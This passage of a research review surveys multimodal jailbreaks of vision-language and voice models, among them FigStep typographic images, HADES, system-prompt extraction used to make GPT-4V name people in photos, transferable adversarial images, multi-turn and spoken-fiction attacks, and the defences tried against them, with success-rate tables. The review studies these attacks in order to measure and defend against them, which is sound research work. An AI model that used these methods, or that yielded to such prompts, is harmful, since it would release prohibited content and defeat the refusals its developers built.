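Qi and colleagues had to search for a pattern of pixels that no person could have designed by hand, whereas a typographic attack only requires writing the request in an image. Developers train VLMs to read signs, documents and screenshots, so a picture of a sentence produces visual tokens with much the same meaning as the sentence. But if a model's refusal training consisted of typed requests, it may not refuse the same request in a picture.

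The attack therefore works best on a model that reads pictures well but has had little safety training with them. It fails on a model that can't read the picture, regardless of safety training.

In November 2023, *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a systematic method. The attacker rewrites a forbidden question as the heading of an unfinished list, turns the heading into a picture of black text on a white background, and adds a typed instruction to complete the list. The typed part is harmless by itself. The attack needs only an ordinary chat window and takes little time to prepare. GPT-4 reworded 50 questions in 52 seconds, and a script drew the pictures in just over one second.

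The text in the picture and the typed instruction work together here. Gong and colleagues contrast this with prompt injection, where text in a picture conflicts with the user's request, as in the hidden-text demonstrations of October 2023.

To measure the effect, the team had GPT-4 write 500 questions on ten forbidden topics, checked them by hand, and asked six open VLMs to answer them. The table shows the percentage of questions that received a prohibited answer. The labels 7B and 13B stand for seven and thirteen billion weights.

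| Model, with the language model inside it | Typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna 1.5 7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna 1.5 13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, Llama-2-Chat 7B | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna 7B | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna 13B | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM, Vicuna 1.5 7B | 8.2 | 87.0 |
| Average | 44.8 | 82.5 |

The 82.5% average is somewhat favorable to the attack because the researchers tried each question five times and counted a success if any reply was prohibited. Even so, on a sample of 50 questions, a single try succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA and about 60% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. The researchers judged the replies by reading them, and an automatic judge gave rates 18 to 20 points lower for the same attack.

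MiniGPT-4 with the larger Vicuna answered 83.4% of the typed questions, so it had hardly any safety training left to defeat. The team read CogVLM's replies and found that its low score on typed questions mostly reflected confusion rather than caution. For example, it said that the image didn't mention any method.

The best test of FigStep is MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, because Meta had put serious effort into that language model's safety training. On seven topics, including hate speech and malware, the model gave prohibited answers to only 5.1% of typed questions, and FigStep raised this to 76.9%. On the other three topics, which concern professional advice, it already answered 67.3% of typed questions. It is debatable whether giving financial advice should count as a jailbreak.

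### How much of the effect came from the picture

FigStep moves the request into a picture and rewords it from a question into a list to complete. Gong and colleagues tested these two changes separately on 50 questions, using the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, and CogVLM. The results are again percentages of questions that got a prohibited answer.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
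|---|---|---|---|
| The question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| The question in a picture, with a typed request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep's picture with no typed instruction | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

The second and last rows use the same words, so comparing them isolates the effect of the picture. Putting the words in an image instead of typing them raised the success rate by 32 points on LLaVA, 60 on MiniGPT-4 and 82 on CogVLM. This is strong evidence that the form of the request matters.

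The third row is surprising because putting the question into a picture and asking for an answer did worse on LLaVA than typing it, with no successes in 50 questions. So moving a request into a picture isn't enough to get past refusals. Gong and colleagues think that a direct request for an answer is more likely to trigger a refusal than a list to fill in. It's also possible that LLaVA got confused, since its replies in this condition were much less fluent than its replies to FigStep.

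The FigStep paper also compared the hidden states at each model's last layer for harmful and harmless questions on three topics. When the questions were typed, the two groups formed separate clusters in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. When the same questions were presented as FigStep pictures, the clusters overlapped, which suggests that the models were no longer telling them apart. In CogVLM the clusters overlapped even for typed questions, so this explanation doesn't fit that model.

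A plot like this is suggestive at best, because reducing thousands of numbers to two dimensions can hide real differences. But this one is consistent with the later, better experiment on hidden states by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

### Printed words and drawn pictures

A picture can also show the forbidden thing instead of naming it. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2023) is a test set that compares the two methods. GPT-4 wrote 1,680 questions on 13 topics and picked out the key phrase in each. The researchers made three pictures for every question, 5,040 in all: an illustration of the phrase from an image generator, the phrase in print, and both together. The typed question leaves out the phrase and refers to the picture instead.

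The researchers tested 12 open models and used GPT-4 as the judge, after three engineers had checked its verdicts against their own. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate was 41.0% with typed questions, 45.4% with the illustration, 71.5% with the printed phrase and 72.1% with both, so the printed phrase accounted for almost all of the increase.

The averages across all 13 topics overstate how dangerous LLaVA-1.5 was before pictures were added and understate how much difference the pictures made. Five of the topics are political questions or requests for legal, financial and health advice, and the model already failed on between 79% and 95% of these when they were typed. Answering a health question without a disclaimer counts as a failure. For the eight topics with clearly harmful requests, such as fraud and physical harm, the average failure rate rises from 11.4% when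 typed to 55.6% with both kinds of picture.

Several of the 12 models had low attack success rates because they misread the picture or described it instead of responding to the question. IDEFICS, for example, avoided harmful answers by producing irrelevant text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring refusals as well as harmful answers, and none of the models they tested did well on both.

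In March 2024, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, combined print, illustration and optimisation in one attack, which they named HADES. It has three stages:

- The attacker replaces the harmful keyword in the typed request with a reference to the image, where the keyword appears in print.
- Above the print goes an illustration. GPT-4 scores a description of it for harmfulness and rewrites the instructions to the image generator, for up to five rounds.
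- On top goes a third image, optimised with gradients to make the model begin its reply by agreeing.

The last stage requires the model's weights, so the researchers tested Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4V with only the first two stages. A person could read or recognise everything they showed these commercial models. The table gives the percentage of 750 harmful requests that got a harmful reply, according to an open classifier whose labels closely matched those of three human annotators.

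| Model | Keyword both typed and in print | Keyword in print only | With illustration | With optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.6 | 58.1 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat | 31.1 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 82.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 34.4 | 51.3 | 71.6 | – |
| GPT-4V | 1.7 | 3.2 | 15.1 | – |

The open models had some help, because the researchers prompted them up to five times until they read the keyword correctly.

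Removing the keyword from the typed text made the attack weaker on LLaVA-1.5 and stronger on Gemini. Li and colleagues attribute this to how well each model reads text in images. LLaVA-1.5 often misread the text and took the request for something innocent. They predict that the attack will improve as models get better at reading, but GPT-4V also read well and gave harmful replies to only 3.2% of these requests. The attack therefore needs a model that can read the text and has weak refusals.

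Adding an illustration to the printed phrase raised attack success on LLaVA-1.5 by 0.6 points in MM-SafetyBench, compared with 20 points in HADES. The most likely reason is that HADES revised its illustrations over several rounds to make them more harmful. Attack success rose with each additional round.

The same study also tested harmful requests typed out in full with a blank image attached. Attaching the image raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful replies from 26.1% to 54.1% and Gemini's from zero to 23.3%, while GPT-4V's fell slightly from 4.8% to 3.9%. Gemini's zero is hard to believe, since the text-only Gemini Pro gave harmful replies to 7.5% of the same requests.

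Adding any image to a request was enough to weaken the 2023 LLaVA's refusals. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found the reverse in 2026, when a blank image made attacks on newer models less successful. This may be because developers have since trained their models on harmful requests that come with images.

### How well GPT-4V held up

The largest early test of GPT-4V gives the most flattering picture of it. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, collected 1,445 harmful questions covering 11 safety policies and tried 29 text attacks and three image attacks on 11 models. Llama Guard, an open moderation classifier from Meta, judged the replies. These are its percentages for FigStep:

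| Model | No attack | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.68 | 35.99 |
| Fuyu | 8.66 | 34.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.93 | 25.90 |
| CogVLM | 6.95 | 16.36 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.39 | 14.52 |
| GPT-4V | 0.00 | 0.07 |

A rate of 0.07% on 1,445 questions is one reply. The other two image attacks used pictures optimised on MiniGPT-4, and neither got a harmful answer from GPT-4V. Image attacks did no better than text attacks against OpenAI's models. The best automatically generated text attack drew harmful replies from GPT-4 on 2.39% of the questions.

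Among the open models, Chen and colleagues found Qwen-VL-Chat the most robust and MiniGPT-4 the least. They attribute this to the underlying language models, since Qwen's developers had fine-tuned theirs on safety data, while Vicuna, which MiniGPT-4 uses, had no such training. Even so, FigStep raised the attack success rate against Qwen-VL-Chat sixfold.

Gong and colleagues reported a success rate of 34% on GPT-4V for the same attack, far above 0.07%, but they counted success differently. They tried each of 50 questions ten times and judged the replies by hand. The questions also included some on legal, financial and health advice. Without any picture, GPT-4V had already given prohibited answers to nine of the questions (18%), and FigStep raised that to 17. FigStep therefore added eight questions, with ten tries at each, and an easier standard for success could account for most of the disagreement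 between the two figures.

OpenAI may also have changed its safeguards between the two tests. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024), by a third team, found FigStep largely ineffective against both GPT-4V and GPT-4o, with a success rate of 3.6% on GPT-4o for hate speech. The paper tentatively attributes this to a defence aimed at such attacks, and allows that FigStep may have worked on GPT-4V when it first came out. It also found GPT-4o more vulnerable than GPT-4V to other multimodal attacks.

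None of these teams could tell whether a refusal came from the model or from the filters around it. There is some evidence that the filters mattered. When Gong and colleagues altered their pictures to get past text recognition, their success rate on GPT-4V rose to as much as 70%. If the model itself had recognised the requests, evading the filter should have made less difference.

Gong and colleagues found another limit of the filter approach when they built a similar filter. Their text recognition software found the words in 89% of FigStep's pictures, but the classifiers that judged those words flagged well under half of them as harmful. A classifier can miss a harmful request that has been reworded as an innocuous heading.

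### Naming people in photographs

Some requests are forbidden only because of the picture that accompanies them. GPT-4V could recognise many public figures, but OpenAI trained it not to identify anyone. According to OpenAI, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in internal tests, and its accuracy at naming them fell to zero.

In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on 100 photographs, mostly of people famous enough to have appeared in the training data. They first got GPT-4V to reveal its system prompt, the confidential instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. They then had GPT-4 rework those instructions into a jailbreak, which they improved by hand.

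GPT-4V refused every time it was asked directly to name the person in a photograph. With the automatically produced jailbreak, it named someone for 59 of the 100 photographs. With the hand-edited version, it named someone for 99 photographs, 95 of them correctly. The same prompts worked less well when translated, producing 65 correct names in Chinese and 31 in Thai. The team had finished its experiments by 20 October 2023, less than a month after the system card came out.

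The attack used ordinary photographs with nothing hidden in them and relied entirely on text to persuade the model, so it is a text jailbreak of a visual ability. It also shows that the refusal rate on direct requests is a poor guide to what happens when someone tries harder. OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98% of direct requests, and Wu and colleagues found that 0% succeeded, yet a different wording got the model to name nearly everyone.

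Wu and colleagues also tried system prompts as a defence. One that emphasised safety made the larger LLaVA-1.5 refuse 85% to 92% of direct requests to name someone. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 never refused outright, although it named people less often.

### Is it only a gap in the training?

Gong et al. and Li et al. both attribute the success of typographic attacks to incomplete safety training, which covered typed requests but not pictures. This view is fairly hopeful because, if missing examples are the problem, developers can add them.

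A study by Li and colleagues offers the most direct evidence for it. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 2,286 examples using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. They paired each harmful example, for which the correct reply was a refusal, with a harmless counterpart so that the model would learn to distinguish the two rather than refuse everything. The harmful examples came from the first half of the HADES data, and the team tested the model on the second half.

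Attack success fell from 79.2% to 6.7% with print and illustration, and from 89.5% to 5.1% with the optimised image added. The second result is encouraging because the training examples included no optimised images. But the researchers don't mention optimising new images against the repaired model, as a real attacker with access to the weights would.

The repair also lowered the model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of ordinary usefulness, from 63.4 to 57.9. Li and colleagues call this drop insignificant, which seems too generous for a loss of about 9%. Because the training and test data came from the same attack, the experiment shows that a developer can easily fix a known attack, but not that the model would resist a new one.

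Li and colleagues also found some support for a different explanation, that training on images makes a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They tested versions of MiniGPT-4 and its successor, MiniGPT-v2, that both used Llama-2-Chat. MiniGPT-4's training left the language model unchanged, while MiniGPT-v2's training fine-tuned it along with the vision components. With a harmful image attached to the request, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful replies 23.5% of the time and MiniGPT-v2 43.9%.

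Damage probably explains some of the difference, though the two models also differ in other ways. But it can't explain the 23.5%, because MiniGPT-4's language model was unchanged and, by itself, gave harmful replies to only 0.13% of the same requests. With images, the model gave harmful replies even though its refusal training was intact, as the incomplete-training view predicts.

Some models also appear able to recognise a harmful picture request when reminded to look for one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues began each request with a sentence telling the model to refuse anything unsafe. On a small version of their test set, this cut attack success on LLaVA-1.5 from 77.3% to 15.7%, without any training. It helped other models less, perhaps because they are worse at following instructions.

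A similar reminder worked less well for Gong and colleagues. When they added it to the system prompt, FigStep's success rate stayed at 92% on LLaVA-1.5, fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4, and fell from 82% to 64% on CogVLM. It's hard to say why one reminder worked better than the other, because they differed in wording and position and were tested against different attacks. A safeguard that depends so much on such details is unreliable.

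GPT-4V is the best evidence for the hopeful view. Its refusal training included pictures, and it did far better than any open model in the tests by Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Filters partly explain this result, but OpenAI measured the 97.2% refusal rate on the model's own replies.

### Longer conversations and newer models

If the fault were simply a lack of examples, later models should have mostly overcome it, and they do resist the original attacks considerably better. In *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026) report success rates against GPT-4o of 12.3% for the MM-SafetyBench pictures and 19.8% for FigStep.

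They then used the same kind of picture in a three-turn conversation, where the attacker begins with a harmless question about the image and works up to the forbidden request. By the third turn, the attack succeeded 77.3% of the time on GPT-4o and up to 82.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the smaller LLaVA-1.6, it reached 91.5%. For an earlier attack, SI-Attack, Das and colleagues quote a success rate of 68.6% on GPT-4o from its paper.

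The scoring probably inflates these numbers somewhat. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated a reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted it as a successful jailbreak if the higher rating was at least 4. A harmless reply could therefore count as a success if just one judge rated it too high. The test set also still included the topics on politics and professional advice. But these problems can hardly explain the whole jump from 12.3% to 77.3%.

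It's less clear that the picture was responsible. Das and colleagues compare their attack with other picture attacks, but settling the matter would require comparing it with the same conversation with the request typed out. They note that spreading a request over several turns also makes attacks on text-only models more successful. GPT-4o's weakness may therefore lie mainly in handling long conversations, which more training on pictures wouldn't fix.

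GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also old by now. For newer models, the most useful figures are the refusal rates Zhang, Li and colleagues measured with and without a picture. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash each kept a little over two-thirds of their refusals when part of the request moved into an image, while the original LLaVA line kept around 2%. The gap between refusal rates with and without a picture has clearly narrowed since 2023, but it remained in these two models, both of them small and cheap to run.

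The hardest cases to train for may be those where the harm appears only when the model combines picture and text. In *MME-Safety* (September 2026), Shi, Lyu and colleagues present a test set for these cross-modal attacks. They labelled each item by type of risk, severity of harm, and how well the picture and the text each conceal that harm. They tested 17 recent models and compared the models' written reasoning with their final answers. They conclude that such combinations easily get past safeguards built for one kind of input, and they want safety training to cover the reasoning as well.

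OpenAI's image synonyms were an early attempt at the same problem. A developer can collect many examples in which a harmless sentence and a harmless picture combine into a harmful request, but an attacker can divide a request in a great many ways, and in even more by spreading it over a conversation. Incomplete training therefore seems to explain the attacks of 2023, and adding examples has worked well against the attacks those examples came from, but later results give much less reason to expect that the training will ever be complete.

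Das and colleagues propose a defence that checks the reply rather than the request. Their system cuts the finished reply into short pieces, has three other language models rate each piece for harm, and withholds the whole reply if any rating is too high. The check works the same way whether the user typed the request, printed it or drew it, but it requires running three more models on every answer.

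## Whether images built on open models work on commercial ones

An attacker without GPT-4V's weights can't use gradients to optimise an image against it. The attacker can instead optimise the image on an open model and upload it to GPT-4V, but it may not work there. Typographic attacks avoid this problem because they don't need gradients.

In 2023, researchers had good reasons to expect that images built on open models would work on commercial ones. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others, and text strings developed by Zou and colleagues had worked on some commercial chatbots.

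### Early signs of transfer

Qi and colleagues built images on each of three open models and tested them on the other two. The table gives the percentage of outputs that Perspective API scored as toxic.

| Image built on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
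| LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Every image raised toxicity on every model, but by very different amounts. The image built on MiniGPT-4 added 23.3 points on InstructBLIP, almost as much as an image built on InstructBLIP itself. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both contain an unchanged copy of Vicuna. On LLaVA, which has a different language model, the same image added 8.7 points, about a fifth of what an image built on LLaVA added.

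The table also makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. For each pair of models, the team reported the most effective of four images, which an outsider could identify only by trying all four. Getting a model to continue a RealToxicityPrompts opening with toxic text is also much easier than getting it to obey a request it would otherwise refuse.

### Fooling Bard

The first well-known test on commercial products came in September 2023, soon after Google's chatbot Bard began to accept images. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered pictures using open models, asked Bard to describe them, and counted a wrong description as a successful attack.

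*Attack Bard* (2023), a research team's code page, lists success rates on Bard of 0% for unaltered images, 22% for images optimised against open vision encoders, and 10% for those optimised against complete vision-language models. The team also reported 26% on Microsoft's Bing Chat and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and in October it added 45% for GPT-4V. Some altered images also got past Bard's image filters.

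So altered images can transfer to commercial models. But the main experiment involved no harmful requests, and a chatbot that misdescribes a photograph hasn't broken any rule. Jain and colleagues' survey counts attacks on a model's correctness (20 of its 65 studies) separately from attacks on its safety training (21).

The press described the study less carefully. The Decoder reported that it showed how easy it is to bypass the safety mechanisms of multimodal models, and said one of the two attacks made them respond to requests they should have rejected, although the code page lists that attack under image description. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* presented the work as a warning about crime. Two years later, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) correctly described the 22% as a rate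 for image descriptions, but also said that closed models remain vulnerable despite robust text-based safety filters, even though those filters have little to do with whether Bard can recognise what is in a picture.

Making a model misdescribe an image is probably easier than jailbreaking it. To cause a misdescription, the attacker only has to change the features that the vision encoder computes, and encoders trained on similar photographs may well share weak spots, as image classifiers do. A jailbreak image has to work through the encoder and the connector and then change how the language model behaves. The results on Bard fit this explanation, since images aimed at encoders alone did twice as well as images aimed at whole VLMs.

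### More than 40 models and very little transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (July 2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tried to find jailbreak images that transfer between models, and mostly failed. They worked with more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they had built themselves. The models combined several vision encoders with language models from the Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The team did not test any commercial models.

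They optimised each image on a whole set of harmful prompts, so that one image would make a model give harmful and useful answers to many requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored the replies for being both harmful and helpful. A reply full of insults would score low, which makes this measure stricter than the toxicity scores of 2023.

In the first experiment, the researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack worked on the model it was built on in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None of the images worked on any other model, even one that shared a vision encoder or language model with the original.

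Researchers usually try to improve transfer by attacking several models at once, in the hope that an image that jailbreaks all of them will also work on a new one. Schaeffer and colleagues built three images, each against a group of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none of those tested outside it.

The team then made the task easier by choosing targets nearly identical to the attacked model. Claude assigned the scores below, which are percentages. For comparison, an image scored about 87.5% on the model it was built on.

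- When the target had started from identical parts but had been trained on additional data, the score rose from about 15% without an attack to between 40% and 60% with one.
- When the target was the same model after three passes through its training data instead of one, the image scored about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
- When the target had the same parts but its developers had trained the connector by itself first, the image had no effect.

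Simultaneously attacking eight models closely related to the target raised the score almost to its maximum, except on the model with the separately trained connector, which remained resistant.

### Two explanations from the same team

That model's resistance led Schaeffer and colleagues to suspect that the connector, which produces the visual tokens, was the cause. When the connector is first trained separately, it starts the main round of training with different weights. If this difference is enough to make a jailbreak image fail, then the way visual features enter the language model must matter a great deal for transfer.

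They also suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom. By their rough count, there are at most about 10^100 possible texts of the length used in GCG, but about 10^2,000,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels. These counts are a poor guide to how easily an attack works on one model, but with so many possible images, the search can find one that works on eight particular models without finding anything that models have in common. The best evidence for this is that jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. It should have taken longer if having to work on all eight had seriously constrained the search.

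Schaeffer and colleagues write that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", and that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated methods. Their experiments are strong evidence that attacks made with the standard method don't transfer, but much weaker evidence about methods nobody had tried yet.

### Models that turn images into discrete tokens

All of these VLMs attach a vision encoder to an existing language model, but some newer models learn from text and images together from the start. Meta's Chameleon, an open model of this kind, cuts a picture into 1,024 pieces and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list of tokens. This rounding makes attacks harder because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the chosen entry the same and so produces no gradient.

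In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a small network to approximate the rounding step smoothly. On the smaller Chameleon model, a single image drew unsafe replies to 72.5% of 80 harmful prompts that weren't used to create it, compared with 2.5% without an attack.

The most successful images would probably fail on an ordinary copy of the model they were built for. They came from a version of the attack in which the small network replaces the model's own image processing, and the network apparently stayed in place during the test. In a related experiment, where the team built a separate image for each prompt, removing the network cut that version's success rate from 70.0% to zero and a second version's from 71.3% to 47.5%.

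Neither version transferred to other models. The larger Chameleon gave no unsafe replies. On LLaVA-1.6, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of one prompt out of 80. Text strings built with GCG did better, reaching 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6 in the best case, though another string, optimised on more prompts, reached only 7.5%.

The larger Chameleon was already a hard target because it refused 98.8% of the prompts without an attack. Rando and colleagues say that Chameleon models also often refuse harmless requests, so the LLaVA result is more informative.

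The team also tried a defence called Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful requests. Although the training used only text, it cut the success rate of images built for individual prompts from around 70% to under 4%. The protected model often produced gibberish.

### Why text transfers better than images

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues offered a fuller explanation of why image attacks failed to transfer. They argue that text attacks can work across models because the models read the same words, while image attacks depend on one model's internal representations, which other models may arrange differently.

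Their mathematical version starts with a very simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers the network computes from the input x, and w contains the weights that turn this list into an answer. If a second network uses a rotated version of φ(x) and adjusts its weights to compensate, it gives the same answer as the first for every input, so any change to x affects both answers in the same way.

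If the attacker instead leaves x unchanged and adds a change δ to the internal numbers, the first network's answer shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation, the second shift is equally likely to go in the right or wrong direction, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)) of the first, where H is the length of the list. With H = 4,096, a typical length for a model with seven billion weights, that is about 1.2%, so the attack has almost no effect on the second network.

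Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of a VLM, while an image acts more like a change to the model's internal numbers. This claim needs support, because users upload pixels, which are input like any other. Their experiments are better evidence than their reasoning, which alone would do little more than redescribe the problem.

They first built GCG text strings on pairs of VLMs from the family Schaeffer and colleagues had used, then tested each string on 14 others without an image. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that strings transferred better between VLMs with the same language model. Image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between models in this family.

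The researchers then compared how different VLMs represent the same photograph. The numbers coming out of the connector weren't similar in any two models. When the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the numbers that go directly into the language model, the attack transferred. This supports the earlier suspicion about the connector, though some of the same people were behind both. An outsider can't use this method, because they can upload a picture to a chatbot but can't enter numbers behind its connector.

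The theory applies only loosely to real networks, which differ from one another by far more than a rotation. The team's VLM experiments used only models with an attached encoder.

### Commercial models in 2025 and 2026

Some later papers report high success rates on closed models, so it matters what each one counts as a success. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 paper whose title claims "over 90% success rate" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They separate it from jailbreaks and group it with work on steering what a model recognises in an image, as Dong and colleagues tried to do with Bard.

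Cui and colleagues aimed to produce jailbreaks, and their paper addresses the failures of 2024 most directly. They argue that earlier images were fitted too closely to one model. Their method, UltraBreak, favours smoother and simpler patterns, and it rewards replies with roughly the right meaning even if the wording differs. The resulting images contain shapes that slightly resemble letters, and the team thinks many VLMs respond to these shapes because they are all trained to read text.

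They built one image on Qwen2-VL, an open model, and used a language model to judge whether each reply satisfied the harmful request. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, the average success rate on five other open models rose from 6.0% without an attack to 52.2% with the image. Schaeffer and colleagues saw far less transfer between unrelated models.

The gains on commercial models were smaller:

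| Model | No attack (%) | UltraBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Average | 20.0 | 32.3 |

Judging from the percentages, each model probably received about 50 requests, in which case the attack produced five to seven extra replies from each. All three are small, cheap models, and the team left out the most harmful requests, partly so that the companies wouldn't block its accounts. The remaining requests were mild enough that two of the models complied with more than a quarter of them without the attack.

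It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the image, because UltraBreak rewords the typed request as well. Cui and colleagues tested the rewording without the image on four of the open models. Average success on AdvBench was 25.5%, compared with 57.6% for the full attack, so the image contributed substantially on those models. They report no such comparison for the commercial models, where the total gain was only about 12 points and the rewording might explain much of it.

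In the paper's comparison with earlier attacks, the method of Qi and colleagues averaged 11.5% on the commercial models, which was worse than no attack. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the image that Cui and colleagues built with the method also failed on Qwen2-VL, the model they built it on.

### Was the threat overstated?

The early alarm was probably overstated for the leading commercial chatbots, at least for jailbreaks. Much of it came from the Bard study, which measured something other than jailbreaks. In the large test by Chen and colleagues, images built on MiniGPT-4 got no harmful answers from GPT-4V. The two most careful attempts to find transfer between open models in 2024 found almost none, and the best later result on commercial products is a modest gain on small models.

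Attackers who want a forbidden answer also have easier options, such as existing attacks and open models without safeguards. Rando and colleagues say in their impact statement that their method adds no new risk beyond these.

The results of Cui and colleagues support this, perhaps more than they intended. They also ran FigStep, the typographic attack, on the five other open models. It succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% for UltraBreak. That difference comes from LLaVA-1.6, which already complied with 80.3% of the requests without any attack. On the other four models, FigStep averaged 71.2% and UltraBreak 66.7%. UltraBreak can use one image for every request, but this advantage matters little because FigStep's images are quick to make.

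The strongest argument that these images threaten commercial models involves companies that lightly fine-tune an open VLM before deploying it, because an attacker can still build images on the original. Schaeffer and colleagues found that images partly transferred in roughly this situation, and transferred almost completely when they were optimized against several closely related models at once. Further training weakens the transfer, so lightly fine-tuned copies are probably the most vulnerable, and keeping their weights secret gives companies little protection.

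Better attacks may also appear. UltraBreak succeeded on open models where a large team had failed less than two years earlier, and researchers are still working on the problem in papers such as *Jailbreak Connectivity: Towards Diverse, Transferable, and Universal Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreak* (2026). Changes in the models could make transfer easier too. Gupta and colleagues point to research suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as the models get larger. If this holds for images, an image built on one large model could start to work on others, including commercial models whose weights are private.

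## Real-time voice and the first spoken jailbreaks

Trying to jailbreak ChatGPT by voice required very little equipment and no access to the model's weights. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) put a laptop about ten centimetres from a phone and played recordings of forbidden questions to the ChatGPT app. They described their target as GPT-4o's new speech-native voice, but the dates suggest that they tested an older system, which changes what their results mean.

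### Which voice the early studies tested

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it demonstrated a new voice mode that could react to a speaker's tone and handle interruptions. Customers got only the text and image features at first. Fortune (2024) reported that the voice mode would reach paying users "in the coming weeks".

The app already had a voice button, but it still opened the cascaded system from 2023. Two days after the announcement, Willison (2024) warned users about this in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*. On 16 May OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app that a new Voice Mode was coming soon. In June it postponed the first limited release by a month, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally provides an update on its anticipated new Voice Mode*. Advanced Voice Mode arrived at the end of July (Axios, 2024).

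Shen and colleagues published their study in May, and *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* followed in June. Both teams used the ordinary ChatGPT app, so they almost certainly tested the older cascaded system, in which GPT-4o answered transcripts. Neither paper mentions this. Shen and colleagues asked their questions in neutral, female and male synthetic voices, and all three had identical success rates in every category. We would expect this if only the words reached the model, although 30 questions are too few to prove it.

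### Reading written jailbreaks aloud

Shen and colleagues chose five questions from each of six areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibits: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violations. Text-to-speech software read the questions aloud, and two of the researchers judged the replies by hand. The study involved about 1,000 voice conversations.

Without a jailbreak, ChatGPT answered 7 of the 30 questions (23.3%). It answered none about illegal activity or privacy, and two of the five questions on each of hate speech, physical harm and pornography.

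The team then took five jailbreak prompts that had worked especially well as text on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had the software read them aloud with the questions. These succeeded in 5 of 150 attempts (3.3%), considerably less often than asking the questions without a jailbreak.

Part of the problem was that the prompts were long, averaging 422 words and taking almost three minutes to read aloud. The app sometimes treated a pause between sentences as the end of the user's turn and replied before the user reached the question. ChatGPT also refused most of these prompts even when the question was harmless, such as asking for the sum of 1 and 1. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised well-known jailbreaks.

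If so, the 3.3% is poor evidence that speech was safer than text, because the same safeguard would presumably stop the prompts in writing. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* supports this suspicion. It tested six popular jailbreak templates as text on GPT-4o and GPT-4V, and none succeeded, although some harmful requests without a template did.

### Spoken fiction

Shen and colleagues next wrote prompts that a person could comfortably say. Each was a short story with an imaginary setting, a character for the model to play and a plot that contained the forbidden request. The prompts averaged 25 words and took eight seconds to speak.

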